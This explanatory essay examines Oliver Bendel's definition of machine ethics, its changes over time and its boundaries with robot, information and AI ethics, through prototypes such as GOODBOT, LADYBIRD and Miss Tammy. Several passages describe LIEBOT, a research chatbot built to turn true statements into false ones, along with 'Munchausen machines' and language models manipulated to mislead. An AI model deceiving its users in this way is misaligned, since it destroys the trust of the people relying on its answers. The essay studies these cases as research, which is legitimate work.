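# Oliver Bendel's definition of machine ethics and its relation to robot ethics, information ethics and AI ethics

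## Who is Oliver Bendel, and where did he publish his definitions?

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher and professor of business informatics at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). He has defined machine ethics (in German *Maschinenethik*) for German-speaking readers since 2012. He uses the term for a discipline that studies the morality of partly autonomous and autonomous machines and also builds moral and immoral ones. Its questions include whether a machine that acts without a human operator can follow moral rules, what those rules might be, and who should put them there. Scholars treat some of the same questions under the names robot ethics, information ethics and AI ethics, which Bendel has also written about. His definitions appear in encyclopedia entries, keyword books, handbook chapters and magazine essays. The wording varies between them, so it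 helps to know when each was published.

Bendel studied philosophy and information science at the University of Konstanz and took his doctorate in business informatics at the University of St. Gallen, according to his preface to *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* (2021). Business informatics (German *Wirtschaftsinformatik*) is the field between computer science and business administration. In an article for the publisher netzmedien (2012), Bendel wrote that its graduates in theory mediate between the two sides but often just join one of them.

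Bendel's doctoral thesis was about pedagogical agents, software characters that show learners around a teaching program, help with problems and pass on subject knowledge. Ten years later, in *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines", 2013), an article for the magazine ict, he asked what happens when such an agent states the opposite of the truth and the learner acts on it. He compared the agent to Descartes's evil demon, the deceiver who could make a person doubt everything. The article also describes a test by one of his students, who put questions such as "Should I kill myself?" to chatbots on company and organisation websites. Most of the bots gave angry and uncomprehending replies or talked in riddles. Only one pointed to a helpline, a national one that was no use to the person the student was pretending to be. The test was for a term paper and the article doesn't give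 the number of bots, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but it shows how a question about dialogue software had become a moral question for Bendel.

Bendel took over a course on computer science, ethics and society at FHNW in 2010 that later became "Informationsethik", according to *AI Ethics at the FHNW*, a post on one of his websites. He now also teaches AI ethics, robot ethics and machine ethics. His data science students have one module in ethical reflecting and another in ethical implementing.

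Several of Bendel's projects concern animals. In a 2016 newspaper interview, excerpted on an FHNW blog in *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (Straumann, 2016), he said that he had nothing against self-driving cars as such but thought them a poor place to apply machine ethics when human lives are at stake. He was instead working on how to avoid collisions with animals. He later designed LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. In a note to his handbook chapter *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019) ("Why do we need machine ethics?"), he rejects all animal experiments and acknowledges that people may call this radical. He has also helped shape the research field of animal-machine interaction, though he did not coin its name, according to *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, a list on his website.

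Bendel's entry on anthropocentrism in *300 Keywords Informationsethik* (2016) links the two interests theoretically. He writes that people who put the human being at the centre tend to overlook the interests of animals, and also the possibilities of machines, including morality. Here he describes animals as having something at stake, but machines only as having possible abilities.

### The encyclopedia and his entries in it

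The *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon* is a German business encyclopedia published by Springer Gabler in Wiesbaden. Its 16th print edition, from 2004, had more than 25,000 headwords by more than 150 authors and covered business administration, economics, law and tax, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon*. Bendel's post *About Inclusive Robotics* calls it the largest economics encyclopedia in the German-speaking world. Schweitzer Online also reprints two endorsements, which are better evidence of the encyclopedia's intended readers than of its actual ones. A student portal wrote in 2006 that it belongs in every business student's basic kit, and the journal *Die Bank* recommended it to people who work in business or are simply interested in it.

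A business encyclopedia is an unusual place to define a philosophical term, but a practical one. An online entry is short, has a named author and has an address that anyone can cite, so a student writing a seminar paper can get a brief definition of machine ethics without opening a monograph. Bendel reuses his entries in this way too. When a committee of the German parliament questioned experts on robotics in June 2016, he answered a question about industrial revolutions with a formulation that he said he had written for a business encyclopedia. It appears in his written answers, *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2016). In an essay on generative AI, he cites his own Gabler entry on that subject.

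Bendel began writing for the encyclopedia in 2012, as he notes in the preface to *450 Keywords Digitalisierung* (2022), and the entry "Maschinenethik" first appeared that year. In October 2012 he also published *Die Moral der Maschinen* ("The morality of machines"), an article for IT practitioners. The online entry may have been revised since 2012, so its current wording may not be the original. The ict article of 2013 preserves his wording from that period. In it, he already describes the object of machine ethics as the morality of machines, above all of partly autonomous and autonomous systems such as drones, trading computers and self-driving cars.

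Other entries soon followed, including one on whistleblowing that FHNW's blog announced in February 2013, according to the list of posts under *Die Informationsethik in der Mitte der Bereichsethiken* (2013). *Medienethik* (2013) covers media ethics, *Soziale Robotik* (2014) covers social robotics, and *Ethikkommission* (2014) covers ethics commissions. "Generative KI" dates from 2023, and an entry on inclusive robotics, meaning robots for people with disabilities, dates from March 2025. Bendel wrote *Informationsethik* (2013) for a different work, the *Lexikon der Wirtschaftsinformatik*.

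None of these publications is of a kind that referees review closely. FHNW's records list the entries on social robotics and ethics commissions as not peer-reviewed. Bendel did publish a peer-reviewed article on the subject, *Wirtschaftliche und technische Implikationen der Maschinenethik* (2014), which covers the economic and technical implications of machine ethics in twelve pages of the journal *Die Betriebswirtschaft*.

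### The keyword books and the handbook

Bendel has also written a series of dictionaries alone. He says he takes material from his Gabler entries and from the websites on information ethics and machine ethics that he has run since 2012 and 2013, then expands and reworks it. *300 Keywords Informationsethik* appeared in 2016, with a second edition in 2019 titled *400 Keywords Informationsethik*. *350 Keywords Digitalisierung* also appeared in 2019 and grew to 450 keywords in 2022, and *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* came out between those two editions. In the 2016 preface, Bendel concedes that writing a dictionary alone in the age of Wikipedia has drawbacks, but argues that it makes the entries consistent and grounds them all in one school, philosophical ethics.

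The same headwords return every few years, so changes in Bendel's definitions are easy to see. For example, the 2016 entry on adaptivity described both machine ethics and robot ethics as design disciplines, meaning disciplines that build something. The corresponding sentence in 2021 mentions only machine ethics. Bendel doesn't comment on the change, and it may be only an editorial tidy-up, but a reader who quotes one edition as "Bendel's view" should know about it.

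Bendel edited the *Handbuch Maschinenethik* for Springer VS, with chapters by several authors. The bound volume is dated 2019, but the publisher put chapters online earlier and allowed revisions. Bendel's own chapter, *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, first appeared in August 2018 and again, in a new version, in December 2019. His introduction, *Einleitung* (2019), presents the basics of the field from what he calls a personal as well as a professional point of view.

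Bendel also published two shorter texts in those years. His essay on machine ethics as a discipline appeared in a 2018 issue on artificial intelligence of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ), the magazine of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. *Die Maschinenethik als neues interdisziplinäres Forschungsfeld* (2019), a seven-page chapter on machine ethics as a new interdisciplinary field, appeared in a J. B. Metzler handbook on human-machine interaction.

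The field already had an English-language literature when Bendel wrote his first entry. Both of his handbook chapters cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on how to give robots and software a capacity for moral decisions, and *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. The German terms he uses, *Maschinenethik* and *moralische Maschinen*, translate "machine ethics" and "moral machines" word for word. Like these books, he holds that the field should try to build such machines and not only discuss them. The *Einleitung* also refers to a 1979 paper by the philosopher James Moor on whether there are decisions computers should never make. Bendel counts Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an important inspiration too, though he notes that Asimov devised them for fiction.

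### The basic vocabulary

Bendel's definitions depend on a distinction between ethics and morality that German keeps more strictly than English. In English, "the ethics of this company" can mean its conduct, its rulebook or the study of either. For Bendel, ethics (*Ethik*) is the discipline that studies morality (*Moral*). In the article for netzmedien, he relies on the philosopher Otfried Höffe, for whom philosophical ethics looks methodically for generally valid statements about good and just action, without ultimately appealing to political or religious authority or to custom. On this account, morality is the framework of rules and values within which people treat one another, nature and themselves. Empirical ethics describes and explains existing moralities, while normative ethics judges them and gives reasons for what people ought to do.

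In Bendel's sense, a robot vacuum cleaner with a built-in rule against sucking up ladybirds has a bit of morality but no ethics, because ethics is the study of morality. In English, "machine ethics" can mean either the rules inside the device or the study of them. Bendel uses *Maschinenethik* only for the study and building of such morality, and he calls the rules and abilities in the device machine morality (*maschinelle Moral*). German speakers don't always keep to this distinction either. In his entry on the ethics of algorithms, Bendel mildly complains that people sometimes say *Ethik* when they mean the morality that the algorithms should secure, which would not require a discipline.

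Höffe's clause about religious authority also leads Bendel to consider religious ethics unusable for his purposes. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* he complains that the German government's commission on automated driving included an auxiliary bishop but no machine ethicist.

A field ethics (*Bereichsethik*) is a branch of applied ethics for one area of life. Medical ethics and business ethics are standard examples, and in his lecture slides *KI und Robotik* (2018) Bendel also includes information ethics, which deals with morality in the information society. Field ethics can overlap, as with RoboRoach, a cockroach with electronics attached that its owner can steer by smartphone. In his entry on animal enhancement, Bendel assigns the assessment of such techniques to the ethics of technology, information ethics and animal ethics together. He adds business ethics if the motive for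 altering the animal is commercial, and the ethics of science if it is research. In his APuZ essay, he stresses that the classical field ethics reflect on their area, whereas machine ethics makes things.

The entry "Agent" in *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* defines a subject of morality as a being or thing from which moral actions proceed, and an object of morality as one that those actions affect. Bendel gives "moral agent" and "moral patient" as the English terms and remarks that they don't quite match the German ones, though he doesn't explain how they differ. The word "affect" is too broad here, since a kick affects a vacuum cleaner, yet Bendel argues against counting machines as objects of morality. His reason is that even highly developed systems cannot feel or suffer and have neither consciousness nor a will to live. He must therefore mean that an object of morality is a being or thing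 that is owed moral consideration.

Adult humans are both subjects and objects of morality, but a being can be one without the other. A dog is an object of morality because people can wrong it, but hardly anyone would call it a subject. Bendel sees machines as the reverse, possible subjects but not objects. He told the parliamentary committee in 2016 that systems which decide for themselves are, "if you like", new and peculiar subjects of morality. Five years later, in the entry "Agent", he allowed that machines can be moral agents of a very special kind, but he still saw no reason to give them the protection a dog gets.

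## What does Bendel mean by machine ethics and by moral and immoral machines?

In 2012 and 2013 Bendel defined machine ethics only by its subject matter, the morality of machines (in the ict article, *hat die Moral von Maschinen zum Gegenstand*). *LADYBIRD* (Bendel 2017), an English conference paper, repeats this definition and cites his 2012 encyclopedia entry for it. By 2018 he also defined machine ethics by what it does. On a slide for a talk that November, he described it as a discipline of design (*Gestaltungsdisziplin*) as well as reflection that works with AI and robotics. In his APuZ essay of the same year, he wrote that machine ethics investigates machine morality and also produces it, in the form of moral and sometimes immoral machines.

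The change has no exact date, since Bendel's 2016 dictionary already used the phrase "design discipline" while the *LADYBIRD* paper still had the old wording a year later. He was also thinking about construction well before he put it in the definition. The ict article matches an ethics of duty with rule-based systems, an ethics of consequences with formulas that weigh outcomes, and an ethics of virtue with self-learning systems. One of its examples is a drone with two rules, to kill every terrorist and to kill no civilian. If the second rule has priority and the terrorist is standing in a crowd, the drone turns away. Bendel then asks whether people will still find this reasonable if the same man has an airliner flown into a nuclear power station a week later.

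The later definition matches what Bendel was already doing, but it also changes who counts as a machine ethicist. A philosopher who argues in a journal that no machine can be moral is doing machine ethics under the old wording, but at most half of it under the new one. In a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* Bendel says that a machine ethics which attempts nothing concrete doesn't deserve its name, though he admits this may be a bold conclusion. The APuZ essay makes the milder claim that machine ethics involves thinking about subjects of morality and "at best" also creating them. He still considers creating them a historic step, because ethicists are building something for the first time and can run experiments with real objects as well as thought experiments.

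### Machine morality and artificial intelligence

Bendel explains the term "machine morality" by comparing it with "artificial intelligence". In German, *Künstliche Intelligenz* with a capital K is the discipline and *künstliche Intelligenz* is the thing it studies. He wants "machine ethics" and "machine morality" to be related in the same way. AI simulates human intelligence, or aims to reproduce its main functions one day. Machine ethics currently simulates only some basic features of human morality. Bendel compares most moral machines to human fundamentalists because they stick rigidly to the rules people have taught them. A few can estimate the consequences of their actions and choose accordingly, but people have taught them those choices too.

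He extends the comparison in the notes to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, where weak machine ethics simulates human morality and strong machine ethics aims at human morality itself. A third possible goal is a machine morality that lacks the weaknesses of human morality, or one that is entirely different, though he says one would have to ask whether an entirely different one is still morality. He would nevertheless like to build self-learning machines that develop their own morality, and he warns that this could be extremely dangerous.

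In the APuZ essay, Bendel begins his argument for calling machines subjects of morality by contrasting them with animals. A dog can't compare its options from a moral point of view and pick the lesser evil, and people say "bad dog" to teach it. Some machines apparently can grasp their options very quickly and then apply a moral rule or estimate the moral consequences. In this one respect, he places an advanced robot between humans and animals.

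Bendel still does not consider the robot good or evil. He follows the philosopher Annemarie Pieper, for whom good and evil presuppose a good or evil will, and machines have no will. He also hesitates to give machines duties. He tried the word *Verpflichtungen* (obligations), in the sense of tasks that people delegate, but then doubted whether even that was right. He divides responsibility into three kinds. A machine might have primary responsibility, in the thin sense that somebody has entrusted it with something. Secondary responsibility, being called to account, is harder to make sense of, because nobody can usefully scold a machine. The third kind overlaps with law, where lawyers can construct an "electronic person", but as an ethicist he is cautious about that.

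Bendel would reconsider his refusal to grant robots moral rights if they could one day feel, suffer or want to live. This concedes little, since he also said in Teachtoday's interview *The moral of the machine* that robots will never have feelings, because feelings need a biochemical basis.

Bendel thinks machine ethicists should focus less on justifying moral rules than on implementing justified rules well. He gives the example of a care robot whose patient begs it to kill him. He leaves the question of whether assisted dying is permissible to other ethicists, while the machine ethicist works on how to design and build a robot that can refuse an order on moral grounds.

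This division of labour assumes that somebody else has already justified the moral rules, but Bendel doesn't always wait for that in his own projects. In the *LADYBIRD* paper he calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple" and says it wasn't essential for them to be particularly sound or widely shared. In that case, a "justified" rule is little more than one for which the designer can state a reason.

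### GOODBOT, LADYBIRD and LIEBOT

GOODBOT grew out of the student's test of chatbots with questions about suicide. Three business informatics students built it in 2013 and 2014 under seven rules that Bendel had written, as he reports in *The GOODBOT Project* (2016). Among other things, GOODBOT must make clear that it is a machine, take the user's problems seriously, not hurt the user, and either not lie or make clear that it is lying. The rules on hurting and lying soon conflicted because the truth can hurt. The students rewrote the rule on lying so that the bot generally tells the truth unless this would break the rule against hurting the user.

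GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence. It then scores the user's messages by checking for emotive words that the designers expected. If the score suggests a risk, it escalates through three levels. On the first two, it asks further questions and tries to calm or console the user. On the third, it offers to open the website of an emergency hotline, using the IP address to find one for the user's location. This fixes the fault of the only helpful bot in the original test. Bendel says GOODBOT is a standard chatbot in ordinary conversation and becomes what he calls a simple moral machine only under extreme conditions.

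LADYBIRD is easier to inspect, because Bendel drew its morality as a decision tree. The tree starts with vacuuming. The robot checks whether something is in its path and, if so, whether it is an animal and how big. If the animal would fit through the suction opening, as a ladybird would, the robot stops and, if necessary, informs the user. A cat is too large to fit, so it needs no protection. If the thing isn't alive, the robot goes on to other factors. To recognise a ladybird, the robot needs a colour sensor, a check for the spots and an image of the whole animal, since a piece of pizza can also be red with dots.

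Bendel calls the tree "annotated" because each branching point has numbered comments that give the reasons for the question. Some reasons are moral, and others concern cost or safe operation. He hopes the comments make the moral assumptions explicit, and a manufacturer could even print these assumptions in the manual. A buyer who disagrees with them can choose another device or have this one modified.

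Bendel's students wanted owners to be able to let the LADYBIRD robot suck up spiders, and he allowed it, although he finds the wish immoral. He calls the robot a kind of hybrid because the rule for ladybirds is fixed, while the owner chooses the rule for spiders. When somebody at a workshop asked whether owners should also be able to have the robot torment cats, he answered that the law already rules this out. He later developed the idea into the morality menu, a set of options with which owners transfer their own morality to a machine. His students built one for a chatbot called MOBO, according to *Towards a Proxy Machine*, a 2020 post on his website. Bendel uses this work to dispute the common claim that moral machines need a universal ethics first, arguing that the residents' morality is enough in a household. His argument is plausible for ladybirds, but much less so for a machine that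 interacts with people who didn't configure it.

LIEBOT began as a reversal of GOODBOT's rule on lying. Before either prototype was built, Bendel (2013) wondered in a magazine article about the planned GOODBOT whether the good bot might need a bad bot beside it, as in a police interrogation. Kevin Schwegler, then a student, built LIEBOT in 2016. It turns true statements into false ones with one of seven strategies, using search engines and WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. In the summer of 2016, LIEBOT stated that Donald Trump was President of the United States, which was false at the time. According to the post *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, it produced this statement in several steps using information from Yahoo. Bendel finds these methods interesting because no human liar works like that.

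Bendel calls any machine that systematically produces falsehoods a "Munchausen machine", after the lying baron. LIEBOT has no intentions, so strictly speaking it can't lie. The post acknowledges this but answers that LIEBOT's makers programmed the intention into it, and it lies on their behalf.

### Why build an immoral machine?

Bendel's reason is that ethics studies good and evil but is not itself good or evil. In the Teachtoday interview he compares the ethicist to a physician, who needn't be healthy. In the APuZ essay he compares machine ethics to physics, which he thinks people should restrict as little as possible because even troubling knowledge may prove useful. He keeps his own immoral machines in the laboratory. He writes that perhaps one should build the "atom bomb of machine ethics" in a laboratory and leave it there, but he doubts whether anyone could keep it locked up.

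Not everybody accepts this. At a panel discussion in Hamburg in November 2017, a woman in the audience told Bendel that a German must not produce evil in order to study it, and that he was a Nazi if he did. In a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, Bendel replies that one has to look at what the evil consists of. He says he would never run a project that harmed people or animals, for example by having people tortured to obtain the vilest lies for LIEBOT.

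Bendel answers the accusation but concedes part of the principle. Historians of crime study evil without producing it, so the neutrality of ethics can't by itself justify building an immoral machine. LIEBOT is justified because it is harmless and people learn something from it. Bendel more or less accepts this when he says that such limits belong to the ethics of science. He told Teachtoday that LIEBOT had shown that a systematically lying machine can destroy trust as human liars do. A laboratory prototype shows that somebody can build such a machine, but whether it destroys trust depends on what happens to the people who use it.

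### The combat robot and the two meanings of "moral"

In the APuZ essay, Bendel writes that one can consider a combat robot immoral in principle, yet it may use an "artificial conscience" to avoid collateral damage, which one could call moral. He concludes that the difference between moral and immoral machines isn't easy to determine and needs more discussion. He has signed petitions against the use of combat robots but doesn't oppose research on them.

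Some of the difficulty goes away once it is clear which part of the machine is supposed to be immoral. In the combat robot, that part is the purpose of the whole machine, while the moral element is one rule inside it. A person can therefore condemn the weapon and still prefer the version that spares civilians. BESTBOT, the successor to GOODBOT, instead has a kind purpose but intrusive means, because it uses facial recognition to notice when a user is in trouble. The abstract of a 2019 chapter by Bendel and two colleagues, which he reprints in *Opportunities and Risks of Facial Recognition*, calls it a moral machine "with some immoral implications".

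Bendel also uses the word "moral" in two senses, to mean either "good", as opposed to immoral, or "concerned with morality", as opposed to having nothing to do with it. The post *22 Chatbots and Voice Assistants* describes both moral and immoral chatbots as "forms of moral machines", so LIEBOT would be a moral machine in the second sense and an immoral one in the first. A LADYBIRD that sucks up spiders for its owner is a moral machine that does something Bendel thinks immoral.

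GOODBOT and LIEBOT both carry out instructions, and a human judgement about lying is the only reason one is called moral and the other immoral. That judgement is not clear-cut. According to slides by Bendel (2017), LIEBOT has an animated avatar that helps users spot its lies. GOODBOT's original rule allowed lies if the bot made clear that it was lying, so LIEBOT comes rather close to obeying that rule.

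### Do machines decide anything?

A more basic objection is that the whole vocabulary is mistaken because machines make no decisions and have no morality. Raúl Rojas, a computer scientist, and Thea Dorn, a philosopher, make a version of this objection in the interview that opens the same issue of APuZ. Rojas says that machines have no deep judgement or intuition, and that responsibility for a self-driving car lies with the people who build it. Dorn adds that machines feel no guilt or pity and have no conscience, and that a car will not care whether it has run somebody over.

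Bendel answers that people who refuse to speak of decisions will soon find it difficult to speak about machines at all. He asks whether there are robots that play football and replies, "In a certain sense not". He also adapts Paul Watzlawick's remark that one cannot not communicate. A self-driving car cannot not decide, he argues, because driving straight on in an emergency is also a decision, which the developer has given it. In the abstract of *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* he recalls that for 40 or 50 years AI researchers were told that systems can't be intelligent by critics who didn't accept that one can speak metaphorically, with an eye to the future. He thinks some metaphors are needed to understand a thing at all, but that calling the brain a computer distorts reality.

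This is a good answer to anyone who wants to forbid the words. "The car decided to brake" is ordinary and useful English, and nobody who says it believes that the car has a conscience. But the analogy with AI is too weak to also support the claim that machines are subjects of morality. A robot that gets the ball into the goal has scored, whatever happens inside it, and people can also judge much of what they want from intelligence by its results. Morality is different on Bendel's own premises, because he agrees with Pieper that good and evil need a will, and a machine that perfectly simulated moral behaviour would still lack one.

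The example of the car has a similar weakness. If driving straight on is a decision that the developer gave to the machine, then Rojas can accept the whole description and say that the developer decided. Bendel half grants this. He says in the APuZ essay that others may speak quite differently, that he only wants to make clear what he means, and that the rest is translation. Taken as a proposal about words, "machine morality" is as legitimate as "artificial intelligence". It can't show that a machine is a moral agent in more than the thin sense of something that selects between options by rules with moral content. (Catrin Misselhorn, writing in the same issue, gives a more demanding account of artificial moral agency.)

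### Moral prompt engineering

Every machine discussed so far ran on rules that somebody had written down. Chatbots built on large language models don't, but Bendel's definition of machine ethics hasn't changed with them. Rellstab and Bendel (2025), in *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering*, begin with the 2018 formula that machine ethics develops moral machines together with AI and robotics.

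"Moral prompt engineering" is Bendel's term for shaping a chatbot's moral behaviour through written instructions and documents, without retraining the model. Myriam Rellstab, then a student, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make Miss Tammy, a chatbot that helps pupils with conflicts online. She wrote 50 instructions, including one to encourage respectful communication, and added sample dialogues and the netiquettes (rules of online conduct) of Swiss schools. Twenty pupils aged 14 to 16 then tested either Miss Tammy or the standard model. Miss Tammy averaged 5.38 out of 6 for politeness and appropriateness, compared with 4.47 for the standard model, and 98% of its answers were clearly formulated, compared with 88%. The authors concede that the group was small, but conclude that people have a simple and cheap way to "moralize" a chatbot that isn't rule-based.

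The pupils' ratings support a narrower claim, that instructions made a polite chatbot more polite. The provider had already placed moral restrictions on the standard model by selecting its training data, training it on human feedback and adding guardrails. *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering*, a 2024 post, compares instructing such a model to turning a tamed tiger into a house cat. The name Miss Tammy also plays on "taming". Rellstab and Bendel admit that the comparison is somewhat misleading, since training stops a lion from attacking the audience but doesn't make it moral.

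It has become harder to say what a machine's morality is. In LADYBIRD, a reader can point to the branch that protects the ladybird. Miss Tammy's instructions are also readable, but only testing can show whether the model follows them in a given conversation. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that the models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to how the prompt was worded and how the options were presented. Rellstab and Bendel also note that responses vary from one dialogue to the next. At the beginning of 2025, the uploaded documents disappeared from numerous custom chatbots for unknown reasons, and Miss Tammy had to be rebuilt. Bendel had described machine morality in 2018 as something that people implant in a machine and that functions there, but part of Miss Tammy's morality was stored in files on a provider's platform.

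Bendel also clarified what he means by an immoral machine in response to language models, which often state falsehoods. In his book *300 Keywords Generative KI*, which *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* quotes, he says that a hallucinating model is not strictly a Munchausen machine, because there is no intent behind the falsehoods, or hardly any that one could prove. A model that somebody has manipulated to mislead comes much closer. So a harmful defect isn't enough to make a machine immoral in his sense, which depends on what its makers meant it to do.

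In recent posts, Bendel applies his old definition to more and more products. In the 2024 post, he counts guardrails and fine-tuning as machine ethics in everyday use. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* (2026) likens Apple's new sliders for the pace and expressivity of Siri's voice to the morality menu. However, a slider for speaking pace has little to do with morality unless it affects how human the voice seems.

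Bendel's emphasis really shifts only in *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, a 2026 list on his website. It includes the "proxy machine with proxy morality", a machine that carries out moral rules defined by humans and has neither consciousness nor responsibility. This is a weaker description than the one he gave in 2018, when he called some machines new, strange subjects of morality. It fits a vacuum cleaner whose owner has set a rule for spiders better than it fits a language model, because much of what the model does in a moral situation comes from its training rather than from rules someone wrote down.

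## How does he separate machine ethics from robot ethics, information ethics and AI ethics?

Bendel separates machine ethics from related fields by the subject of morality, meaning who or what performs the moral action. The subject is a person in medical ethics, business ethics and information ethics, but a machine in machine ethics. In *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, Bendel (2015) puts the field ethics he discusses under human ethics because humans are their subjects.

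Two years earlier, Bendel (2013) had already applied the criterion to examples in *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics*, an article for the journal AI & Society. He pairs humans, animals and machines in every possible way, which gives nine relationships, such as a wolf scaring a hiker out of its territory or a milking machine milking a cow. Most of them have little to do with morality. To identify the moral ones, Bendel rules out animals as subjects. He also rules out machines as objects, though he notes that people dispute this. That leaves four relationships, in which a human or a machine acts on a human or an animal.

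Bendel names machine ethics only in the two of his four examples where a machine acts. When a chatbot responds angrily to a user who says they intend to kill themselves, he names machine ethics and human ethics. When a drone shoots an animal it has mistaken for a human, he names machine ethics and animal ethics. In the other two examples, a human acts. A doctor who treats a patient against the patient's declared will is a case for medical ethics, and an elderly man who eats a rare steak in a restaurant is a case for animal ethics.

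In the machine cases, the victim determines the extra discipline. Bendel says that human beings belong to human ethics whether they are subject or object, and that animals belong to animal ethics as objects. So he is sorting by two things at once, and he concedes that the names of the disciplines "might be located in different categories". A tidier scheme would define human ethics and machine ethics by their subject, and animal ethics and medical ethics by their object or area of life, but the angry chatbot would then not be a case for human ethics, since no human is acting.

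The criterion gets harder to apply when three parties are involved. When a farmer uses a badly adjusted automated stable and a cow suffers, Bendel assigns the case to animal ethics and technology ethics, which covers the use of technology in general. When a self-driving car runs over a blind man's guide dog and the man loses his orientation, he assigns it to machine ethics, together with animal and human ethics. A machine harms an animal in both cases, but he takes the farmer to be acting in the first and the car in the second. However, an automated stable also does a lot with nobody present, and somebody programmed the car. Bendel acknowledges the problem when he asks whether a jogger with a microcomputer is having his performance analysed or the machine is analysing the jogger. He settles for the view that the jogger still seems to be in control. One therefore has to judge how autonomous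 a machine is, which is a matter of degree, before assigning it to a discipline.

### Information ethics and the robot vacuum cleaner

In 2013, Bendel explained information ethics as the study of how people in the information society behave, or should behave, when they offer and use information technology and digital media. Bendel and Kreis, in *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht* ("Social robots from an ethical perspective", 2021), add AI systems and robots to these technologies. They insist that the field covers every aspect of using the technologies, not only data, and they include computer ethics, net ethics and media ethics in it. They say one can regard the newer term "digital ethics" as a foreign body in German-language philosophy.

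In a lecture in November 2018, Bendel asked two sets of questions about each of a series of machines, one from the field ethics and one from machine ethics. One machine was the JISIWEI i3, a Chinese robot vacuum cleaner with motion detection and a surveillance camera that sends live pictures of the home to the owner's phone. From the field ethics, he asked what should happen to the personal data it collects and the information about people's homes that it passes on. From machine ethics, he asked whether it should spare small animals and whether it should have a menu for setting its morality, which might let it kill spiders. He also asked whether it should be able to exclude residents from its surveillance.

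The lecture slides don't specify which field of ethics the data belong to. They belong to information ethics under Bendel's definition, and Bendel and Kreis later put spying by mobile robots in the same field.

Small animals, however, appear in both lists. Under the field ethics, Bendel asks what to think about the animals that the vacuum cleaner sucks in and kills. Under machine ethics, he asks whether it should spare them. So the topic doesn't decide which discipline a question belongs to. The grammar is a better guide, because nearly all the machine-ethical questions have the form "Should it do this?", with the machine as the one that acts. Some of his other examples follow the same pattern:

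| Machine | A question from the field ethics | A question from machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot that works beside people | Does it supplement the worker or replace them? | Should it tell on a worker who ignores the rules? |
| Security robot | How should people judge its surveillance? | Should it make arrests on its own? |
| Parcel robot | What if it can see under a skirt or kilt, and what happens to the data? | Should it leave out faces and intimate areas when it analyses its surroundings? |
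| Pepper, a companion robot | Should shops use its emotion recognition to understand customers better? | Should it show emotions although it has none? |

In the lecture, Bendel also used the example of Lio, a care robot with an arm that can fetch and hand over things. Questions for the field ethics include who is responsible for faulty care, whether a robot can spare patients the shame they would feel in front of a human, and whether it competes with nurses. Machine ethics deals with how the robot should behave when several people need care at once and how it should react when a patient wants it to kill him.

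Bendel doesn't regard the last question as science fiction. In his APuZ essay, he explains that people can train some care robots by moving the robot's arms and fingers or by demonstrating a movement. In principle, somebody could therefore teach one to strangle a patient, though technical standards exist to prevent this. Whether to allow assisted dying is a question for medical ethics, and only the robot's ability to refuse is one for machine ethics.

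The grammatical test is unreliable because anyone can reword the questions. "Should the parcel robot leave out faces?" becomes "Should the manufacturer build a parcel robot that leaves out faces?" The subject is now a manufacturer, so the question belongs to technology ethics or information ethics, although the robot hasn't changed. Bendel could reply that the reworded question misses what interests him, which is how an unsupervised robot gets from its sensors to a choice. That is a good reason to treat the design work as a separate task, but a weaker reason to say that there is a new subject of morality.

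The two kinds of question can also conflict in one machine. GOODBOT's search for the right emergency number is part of its morality, but Bendel points out that reading the user's IP address to find the number might infringe the user's right to control their own data. He calls this a new dilemma. He wants technology ethics and information ethics involved in such projects because they "steer the perspective away from the machine towards the human being".

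Some questions about machines fall outside machine ethics. Bendel wants machine ethicists and animal ethicists to work together on military drones that recognise animals as worth protecting. This work could lead to the conclusion that nobody should use such drones, but he says that this is not a matter for machine ethics, so a machine ethicist who opposes the drones would have to argue against them from another field of ethics.

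### Robot ethics as a "germ cell"

Robot ethics is harder to classify because Bendel gives the term two meanings. In the 2013 ict article he calls it a "germ cell" (*Keimzelle*) and a special field of machine ethics. By "germ cell" he means that machine ethics grew out of robot ethics. He dates robot ethics as a serious discipline to the 1990s, when robots were the most conspicuous autonomous systems and the humanlike ones made people wonder whether they could be subjects of morality. People later asked the same question about drones, trading computers and self-driving cars, so the field needed a broader name.

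"Special field" refers to scope, since robots are only some of the machines that could follow moral rules. In his APuZ essay, Bendel suggests teaching 3D printers not to print weapons. Such a printer would have to recognise weapons in the files people give it. Few people would call it a robot, but its refusal to print them would be an example of machine morality.

Bendel qualified the formula in 2017, in a passage that the philosopher Janina Loh quotes in *Roboterethik* (2019). He calls robot ethics a germ cell and special field of machine ethics unless one understands it as a field ethics, which he says people increasingly do. As a field ethics, it would be about how people build, use and treat robots.

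Bendel and Kreis allow both readings and add variants. Robot ethics may be the part of machine ethics that deals with robots. It may also deal with the moral status of machines, especially whether they have rights, or with the consequences of using them. Bendel and Kreis leave open whether robot ethics would then be a new field ethics or part of an existing one, such as information ethics.

In practice, they mostly use the term "robot ethics" for a field ethics. One of their cases is a sex robot that says it doesn't want sex and a user who "forces" it anyway. They argue that the robot is not an object of morality, so the user doesn't wrong it. One can still condemn him for overriding a refusal, even a simulated one, and worry that he is practising for doing the same to real people. The moral subject here is plainly the human user. Later in the chapter, they list robot ethics with technology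 ethics and information ethics as field ethics that have to work with machine ethics, which places robot ethics outside machine ethics.

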